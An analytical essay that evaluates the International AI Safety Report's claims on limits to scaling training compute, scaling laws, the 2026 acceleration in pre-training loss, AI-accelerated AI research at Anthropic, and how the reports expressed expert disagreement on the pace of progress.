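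The other option is synthetic data, which AI models generate for training. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report called the evidence for it mixed. Adding human data and filtering out poor examples both seem to reduce the risk of model collapse. Meta used synthetic data at several stages of training Llama 3.

Synthetic data also takes compute to produce. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer might use as much compute to generate the data for a new model as to train it, which would double the total. For the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training.

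Bengio and colleagues concluded that developers could get more data in several ways. Reasoning models already learn from their own answers once these have been checked, but this doesn't show that developers could replace hundreds of trillions of tokens of ordinary text with text written by a model.

### Money

In May 2024, Bengio thought the largest technology companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger but would find further growth harder to finance. The 2026 edition projected that the computing cost of the largest runs would rise from about $500 million to between $1 billion and $10 billion in the next generation. Epoch AI reports that training costs have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, $500 million in 2025 would become about $260 billion in 2030.

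Building the data centre for a 10,000-fold run would cost a similar amount. New Carlisle's 1.1 GW cost about $35 billion, so 6 GW at the same price would cost about $190 billion. The Information reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, 6 GW would cost $300 billion. The owner could use the site for other work afterwards, but would have to find the money before knowing how good the model was.

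AI companies now earn enough that such sums seem less far-fetched than they did in 2024. Stewart reported annualised revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI in October 2026. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, more than its annualised revenue.

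Much of the construction depends on larger companies that rent out computing power. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep increasing their spending after that, they would have to borrow or use their savings. The biggest technology companies were on course to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

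Bonds are only part of what these companies may have to pay. The Bank of England estimates their total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company then gets into trouble, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank warned that such links made stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to others.

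A financial shock could suddenly stop the growth of compute, even if there were enough chips and electricity. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026), a study of Anthropic's expansion, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both can be true, because companies can borrow easily until shortly before a crisis.

The 2026 edition is less reassuring about money than about the other three main limits. Bengio and colleagues thought companies could probably get past the limits on power and chips until 2030 and had ways to find more data. But they did not know whether investment would continue at the necessary level, and wrote that compute growth would slow substantially without it.

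### The case for a slowdown before 2030

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after about 2027 to 2029. Natural text would run out at around the same time. At that slower pace, an increase in compute like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. Their length has grown about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that they could last a year by around 2029. Few developers would want a longer run, because better methods and chips would appear before it finished. Once runs stop getting longer, companies will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

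The table shows how much this matters. It starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026, the amount used to train Grok 4, on the assumption that nobody has secretly completed a much larger run.

| Growth in training compute | Largest run at the end of 2030 | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year, the recent trend | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 16,000 |
| 4 times a year | 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6,400 |
| 3.5 times a year, from 2.5 times more computing power and runs 1.4 times longer | 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3,800 |
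| 4 times a year until the end of 2028, then 2.5 times | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2,500 |
| 2.5 times a year, the growth in chip supply | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1,000 |

The largest training run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year for four years to reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. A slowdown in 2028 would probably make companies miss that target.

One good reply to this case is that leading AI companies can grow faster than the chip industry for several years. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their computing power about fourfold in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, also concludes that growth in compute, investment, data and energy can continue until 2030. It treats a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

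These replies are more convincing about the next two years than about 2029 and 2030. A company with 10% of the world's chips can double its share at most three times, to 80%.

### Verdict on the 2030 projection

It is too early to test the projection that training compute can grow to about 10,000 times GPT-4's by 2030, or the expectation that the pace will become infeasible afterwards. Bengio made the projection conditional on investment and policy, so a lack of money would not refute it, but policymakers would still see much smaller training runs than the trend suggests.

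Chips now look like the tightest physical limit, whereas in 2024 Epoch AI expected it to be electrical power. Companies are building gigawatt data centres in about two years, but the supply of compute is growing only half as fast as training compute has grown. Spending is harder to predict, because it could fall within months if investors became less confident.

The size of the largest training run will give an early indication of whether growth is continuing. To stay on trend from Grok 4, it would have to reach about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027 and 10²⁸ by the end of 2028. If it falls behind, the reason should be fairly clear. A shortage of chips would leave powered buildings without equipment and raise the price of memory, while a shortage of electricity would leave finished chips in storage. If companies cancelled orders while both were available, the problem would be money.

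## Whether larger models overcome the limits of earlier ones

Even if companies can keep using more compute, the models they train may not become much more capable. In May 2024, Bengio said a key question behind the disagreement over AI's pace was whether they would. Developers might make rapid progress by scaling up their models and refining existing techniques, or this approach might be so fundamentally limited that only unpredictable breakthroughs could take AI much further.

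### Scaling laws

Developers judge pre-training by a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11, so better predictions produce lower values. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over many tokens.

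A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every word that someone will write. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

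Each model in the table has ten times the weights of the one above it and is trained on ten times the data, which takes about a hundred times the compute.

| Weights | Tokens | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.184 | 11.3% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 16.3% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 17.3% |

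The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.247, the second by 0.123 and the third by 0.062. Each increase requires a hundred times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by about half as much.

Bengio pointed out that scaling laws summarise experiments and that there is no mathematical guarantee they will hold for models larger than those tested. They had been reliable up to then, and he reported that many researchers thought scaling had driven most of the recent increase in advanced abilities.

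### Why a lower loss does not show which abilities will appear

A language model's loss is its prediction error averaged over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. A model that learns to add long numbers gets better at predicting only the few tokens that complete a sum, which barely lowers the average. Slightly better grammar could lower it by the same amount.

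Bengio therefore thought it unclear whether anyone could predict far in advance if and when a specific ability would appear. This was still unclear in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

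Some abilities, which some researchers call "emergent", seem to be absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones, sometimes quite suddenly. Bengio gives the example of adding large numbers accurately. If abilities do emerge this way, dangerous ones could appear without warning.

But the suddenness may come from how researchers score the models, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit sum as correct only if all ten digits are right, and the model's errors are independent. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get 0.1% of the sums right. At 70% per digit it gets 3%, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. A chart of correct sums would show almost no progress and then a steep climb, while a chart of correct digits would show steady improvement.

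Bengio took this as a sign that better measures might let researchers predict some abilities earlier. But a model that gets seven digits out of ten right is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum, so the useful ability still appears suddenly. Researchers also have to know which ability to look for before they can choose a smooth measure of it.

Performance can also get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. For instance, when asked to complete "absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", a larger model is more likely to write "fonder" because it has memorised the saying more firmly. Bengio added that some of these declines looked like random fluctuation, and that some might reverse in much larger models. Inverse scaling is a good reason to test each new model on tasks the last one could do, but weak evidence that scaling in general will fail.

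### The dispute over deep learning

Nearly all modern AI uses deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The interim report describes two views of how far deep learning can go, but its text does not name anyone who holds them.

On the first view, past progress had brought real advances in understanding and reasoning, and much more compute, "perhaps" with moderate conceptual innovations, could lead to AI that performs at a broadly human level or better on most cognitive tasks. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft took a similar view in a 2023 paper, arguing that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence.

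On the second view, deep learning lacks essential parts of intelligence, and scaling alone will not supply them. The report lists four:

- **Causal reasoning**, or working out what makes something happen as well as what usually goes with it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has long made this criticism.
- **Abstraction from limited data**, as when a child learns a new word from a few examples.
- **Common sense** about everyday situations.
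- **World models**, which let a system predict what would follow from different actions. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, made them the centre of his 2022 proposal for a different kind of AI.

If these researchers are right, human-level AI needs major breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict. Bengio thought the next one could take many years. Even then, developers might be slow to use it at scale, because they have built their equipment and habits around existing methods. The most important innovation of recent years was the transformer, the architecture used in most leading language models. It dated from 2017, and no alternative had consistently and substantially beaten it.

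Bengio noted that both views could be partly right. Models reasoned less well than most people but improved with each generation, and many researchers were trying to add slow, rule-based reasoning to them.

In January 2025, Bengio wrote that no one had established that scaling laws were breaking down, "despite ongoing news reports". Later editions of the report attributed much of the recent progress to post-training and inference, so the practical question became which stage of a model's training or use should get more compute, rather than whether more compute would help.

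### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

The news reports Bengio mentioned were presumably those of November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI released its new model as GPT-4.5 three months later, and many users were unimpressed.

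Two years later, internal figures from OpenAI made it possible to check these reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a chart with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) showing the losses of the company's base models on a fixed set of code from its own programs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then compared these losses with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table uses the figures reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article by 机器之心.

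| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 is the table's closest test of scale. It had better pre-training than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, with reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

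GPT-4.5's lower loss suggests that scaling had not stopped working. Pre-training still improved the model, but reinforcement learning had become a much better way to spend money. The reports were therefore right that customers would be disappointed, but their disappointment was poor evidence that scaling had reached a limit.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pre-training improved little for nearly three years. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. By this measure, almost all the progress between them came after pre-training.

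### The fall in loss during 2026

Pre-training then began to improve again, and quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for released models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the ratio between roughly four and ten.

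In terms of Raschka's example, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%. An unreleased model from November, with a loss of 0.732, reached 48%. These small gains per token add up over a program, which contains many thousands of tokens.

The ratio of seven depends partly on slow progress in the baseline period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, then hardly moved in the main line of models until 2026. The baseline rate averages one large improvement and a long standstill, so it does not describe a normal pace of pre-training.

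The measurement also has problems. OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress between the two models. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokens again.

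Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact, because the company measured its models on different data. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November, the best internal model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.043 a year. The two companies' losses are in different units, but each company's rates can be compared with its own earlier ones. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled, which is a real acceleration but far less than sevenfold. Even this may be slightly too high, since an internal model appears on the chart before customers can use it.

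Abilities did not start improving seven times faster either. According to 机器之心, METR found no matching acceleration in the capability index, which is unsurprising if reinforcement learning had already been raising scores quickly while the loss stayed flat.

### Scale or new methods

According to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows steadily. A sudden acceleration must therefore have another cause, such as a jump in compute or better methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates, which would help distinguish between these two causes. OpenAI has not published the compute figures.

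The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the fairly ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. OpenAI could then use the spare compute it had built up for one or more larger runs before GPT-6.2 Astra. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a proven one. If it is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas AI-written research could keep the pace high.

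Anthropic's leaders give more credit to methods. Kaplan wrote that recent gains had come mainly from better algorithms, so much so that total training compute was a much worse guide to ability than loss. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His colleague Sam McCandlish also attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation for efficient research, but they gave up some of the company's secrecy by disclosing the compute figures.

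The gains from "better methods" may come mostly from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

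But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times less than the limit Kaplan mentioned. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible. Without those designs, training could become unstable or run out of memory.

When a new design helps more at larger scale, it is hard to divide the credit for progress between the design and the extra compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a new design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Most of that gain requires both the new design and the extra compute, so it can't be credited to either alone.

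### What each side can still claim

The past two years have strongly favored the view that scale with moderate innovation would be enough to overcome the limits of earlier models. Developers trained neural networks first to predict text and then to solve problems with checkable answers, and the resulting models produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such models fundamentally lack abstract reasoning. But GPT-4.5 showed that scale alone was not enough.

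The sceptics can reply that reasoning training was the sort of new idea they had said was missing. If so, it arrived much sooner than they expected, since OpenAI announced o1 only four months after the interim report warned that a breakthrough could take many years. Their case is now strongest outside mathematics and programming. The 2026 edition still described poor spatial reasoning and robots that coped badly with surprises, which fit the criticism about world models. Leading models also learn from trillions of words, so their success is weak evidence that they can learn from limited data as people do, and o3's low score on the harder version of ARC-AGI is another reason to doubt it.

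The January 2025 remark about scaling laws has held, since OpenAI's larger model did have a lower loss and no later evidence shows that the laws have broken down. Bengio worded the broader question too loosely to test, because neither side said how large a "moderate" innovation could be before it counted as a breakthrough.

OpenAI has since made a somewhat more definite prediction. It linked its breakthroughs in mathematics to a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI's best model would enter that range in early 2027. OpenAI would still need to name the abilities beforehand for this to be a real test.

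## AI used to speed up AI research

One possible cause of faster progress in 2026 is that AI systems were doing part of the research. The May 2024 interim report covered this possibility in one paragraph. Developers were already using language models to write programs, improve prompts, choose training data and produce examples that people would otherwise have written. The report said the effect on AI research would become harder to predict as the systems improved.

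The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 gave the subject a short section, which added examples of AI being used to design AI chips and of prototypes that proposed research ideas. It said that the effect on the pace of progress had "received little study". It cited mixed test results. OpenAI's o1 made partial progress on two of seven hard tasks that resembled AI research, such as making neural network code run faster. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in AI research engineering, AI agents did better than human experts when both had two hours or less, and worse when both had eight hours or more.

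The First Key Update has no section on the subject, but it mentions in passing that better mathematical reasoning helps with AI research and that researchers were using AI to optimise algorithms.

The 2026 edition covers this in much more detail. It cites a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Estimates rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, assuming AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

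The edition also includes four OECD scenarios for 2030. In the fastest, AI coding assistants contribute more and more to AI development, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues warned that "decades of progress could happen in years" if each advance helped to produce the next. But they said the size of this effect was unclear and called the evidence on it "minimal".

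### The feedback loop

Seven months later, Bengio co-authored a more urgent paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its other authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, which in effect enlarges the workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. If this compressed years of progress into months, the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

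The paper focuses on software because a company can use a new model for research almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

### Why the slowest work sets the pace

A much larger or faster workforce may speed up research only a little. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do half of the work ten times faster. People still need 50 days for their half, and AI needs five for the rest. The project now takes 55 days, which is only about 1.8 times faster.

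In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

As long as people do half the work, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. Automating the last few per cent of the work speeds up research far more than automating the first few. A small speed-up today is therefore weak evidence that full automation would also have a small effect.

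Computing power for experiments is a second limit. Suppose that researchers spend 40 of the 100 days waiting for experiments to run, and AI does half of the other work ten times faster. The project then takes 40 + 30 + 3 = 73 days, a speed-up of about 1.4. If AI did everything except the experiments instantly, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5.

AI could ease this limit by choosing better experiments or by trying ideas on small models first. How far that would help depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, which nobody yet knows. A company with enough chips for 100 experiments a month could run only ten if each had to be ten times larger. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software advances alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in this way.

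Long training runs may slow the loop too. If each new model takes three months to train, a company that trains models one at a time can produce only four a year, however fast its researchers work. Developers could partly avoid this by improving the same model repeatedly after pre-training.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

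The second figure is more relevant to the question, but by itself it implies a fairly modest gain. If that 26% had previously taken 26% of staff time, doing it instantly would make research only 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with the other 74%.

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This does not make research eight times faster. A forum discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, gives a reason for doubt. If coding used to take half of the time, and each result needed a fixed amount of code, then the amount of code could only double even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise suggests that staff now use code more freely, for example to test ideas that would not have been worth the trouble before, many of which will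 fail.

### Tests on research tasks

AI has improved quickly at carrying out research that someone else has planned. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Favaro and Clark, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. They also say Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment.

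Finding improvements is harder. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, most of it spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models the same task and a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. But the models started from code that people had already heavily optimised, so the easy gains were gone.

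Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether leading models can automate AI research, also gave a negative result in October 2026, which Stewart sums up as "not yet". GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. However, AI systems have independently found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did, and an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

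### What staff believe

Staff estimates are higher than these tests would suggest. A developer's system card, which describes a new model and its safety tests, reported that the most active users of AI gave a median estimate that it had doubled their output and a mean estimate that it had more than tripled it. The forum user wunan quotes the figures in a discussion where others doubt them, partly because developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

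Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

Timing the work directly has also become difficult. METR noted in February 2026 that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much a person gets done.

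### An outside estimate

The best independent evidence comes from the eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question | METR's answer | Kind of evidence |
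|---|---|---|
| How much faster has Anthropic's capability index grown since October 2025? | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Measurement |
| How much faster has the index grown for all developers' models? | 1.4 times | Measurement |
| How much faster is Anthropic improving its models overall? | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Judgment |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Judgment |

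The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and the overall estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Other reasonable ways of analysing Anthropic's index give an acceleration of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

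The last row matters most for the feedback loop, but the evidence for it that outsiders can check is the weakest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR took no payment, but readers have to trust its interpretation of data they cannot see.

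Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but privately said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

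The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company crosses when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

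### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

A one-off doubling of the pace would be important, but an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. That can happen only if AI-driven research improves AI faster than new improvements become harder to find.

Economists describe this balance with a number *r*, the "returns to research effort", which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so the workforce grows in step with software quality. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total research multiplies the workforce by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes 2/2.3 as long, or 13% less time. If *r* is 1.9, it takes 46% less time. If *r* is 0.7, it takes 23% longer, and progress gradually slows.

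Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Those are demanding conditions. The estimates come from limited historical data, from a period when companies were also adding compute quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from researchers' work alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that developers will need more automation just to maintain the current pace. METR's results suggest that the pace rose at Anthropic, which counts against this possibility, but they cover only one year at one company.

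Mowshowitz (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.) He stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and says a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

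The lack of visible bottlenecks is only weak evidence that that trend will continue, because bottlenecks matter more as AI gets faster. If AI does 80% of the work in the 100-day example, doubling its speed from the human level saves 40 days, but doubling it from ten to twenty times the human level saves only four.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI must already have made research work far more than twice as fast, because AI does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data. This is probably right if AI caused most of the acceleration, but it also means that doubling overall progress again would require another very large increase in research speed.

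*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than people. These figures would show which parts of AI research still depend on people and whether chips are becoming the main constraint.

### Verdict on the weight the reports gave it

Covering this topic in a paragraph was reasonable in May 2024, when language models wrote short programs and there was almost no evidence about their effect on research. Bengio remarked in January 2025 that the effect had received little study, which was accurate then, but METR and the companies have since studied it in some detail.

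The First Key Update gave too little space to the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's forecasting study had already been out for about two months, and its question was important enough that the next edition used it. Bengio could not have reported Anthropic's figures on AI-written code, though, because the company did not release them until June 2026.

The 2026 edition gave AI-accelerated research about the right weight. Its evidence ended in November 2025, only weeks into the period in which METR found faster progress. Its judgment that the size of the effect was unclear has *held*, because the plausible range runs from 1.3 times, a modest gain, to 3 times, roughly the pace that forecasters had thought unlikely. The OECD's fastest scenario is *not yet due*. The edition's main omission was a calculation like the one above, which would have shown policymakers why they should watch the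 share of research that still needs people.

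## How the reports set out expert disagreement on the pace of progress

Researchers disagree about the overall pace of AI progress and about how much AI speeds up its own development. All three full-length editions describe this disagreement. The wording changed each time, but it always left nearly every outcome open.

### How the wording changed

| Edition | Period | Possible paces | Support for each |
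|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report (May 2024) | The near future | From a slowdown to extremely rapid progress | Some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely" |
| First full report (January 2025) | Coming months and years | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Expert opinion and evidence supported each |
| 2026 report (February 2026) | Up to 2030 | Plateau, slowdown, current pace or dramatic acceleration | Little consensus on which was most likely |

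One person could hold both of the views that the 2024 wording seems to set against each other. A researcher who gave a slowdown an 85% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance would consider a slowdown by far the most likely outcome and extremely rapid progress possible. The real disagreement was with experts who thought extremely rapid progress was likely, and Bengio did not say how many there were.

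In January 2025, Bengio wrote of three possible paces of AI progress that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". This is true in the weaker sense that there was some evidence for each pace, since models kept improving with scale but still failed at some simple problems. But evidence cannot make all three more probable at once. If a policymaker starts by giving each pace a one-in-three chance, and evidence then raises rapid progress to 50%, the other two together must fall to 50%. A reader could easily have mistaken Bengio's sentence for the claim that the evidence was evenly balanced.

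Neither edition defined "slow" or "rapid". The 2026 wording is better because it compares future progress with the current pace, which researchers can measure. Bengio and colleagues also judged that events since January 2025 had largely matched the rapid trajectories in the range published that month. But they widened the range for the years ahead by adding a plateau at the lower end.

### Unnamed experts

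The sentence about a slowdown being "by far most likely" is in the interim report's summary and has no citation. The report's chapter on capabilities cites one work for the view that scaling with moderate innovation could produce broadly human-level AI, and five for the view that deep learning lacks essential parts of intelligence. The January 2025 report cites one and four, respectively. These counts are weak evidence of how many researchers held each view, because one sceptic may write several papers and many researchers never publish their expectations.

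The contributors had very different expectations. The senior advisers to both full reports included Daron Acemoglu, an economist who has predicted fairly small productivity gains from AI over ten years, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI may surpass people within decades. An anonymous poll of the 96 contributors to the first full report would have shown readers the spread of opinion without anyone having to defend a number in public.

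Because the interim report does not name the experts, readers also cannot use it to check who was right. A government choosing advisers in late 2026, for example, could not learn from it which researchers in 2024 expected a slowdown.

### Words without numbers

The UK government partly modelled the rules for the series on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the writers did not adopt the IPCC's likelihood scale. That scale, set out in guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010), ties common words to probabilities. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. IPCC authors separately state their confidence, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence.

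On such a scale, "possible or likely" could mean almost any probability from 1% to 99%. Even "by far most likely" is vague, since it might mean a 95% chance, or a 60% chance with two alternatives at 20% each.

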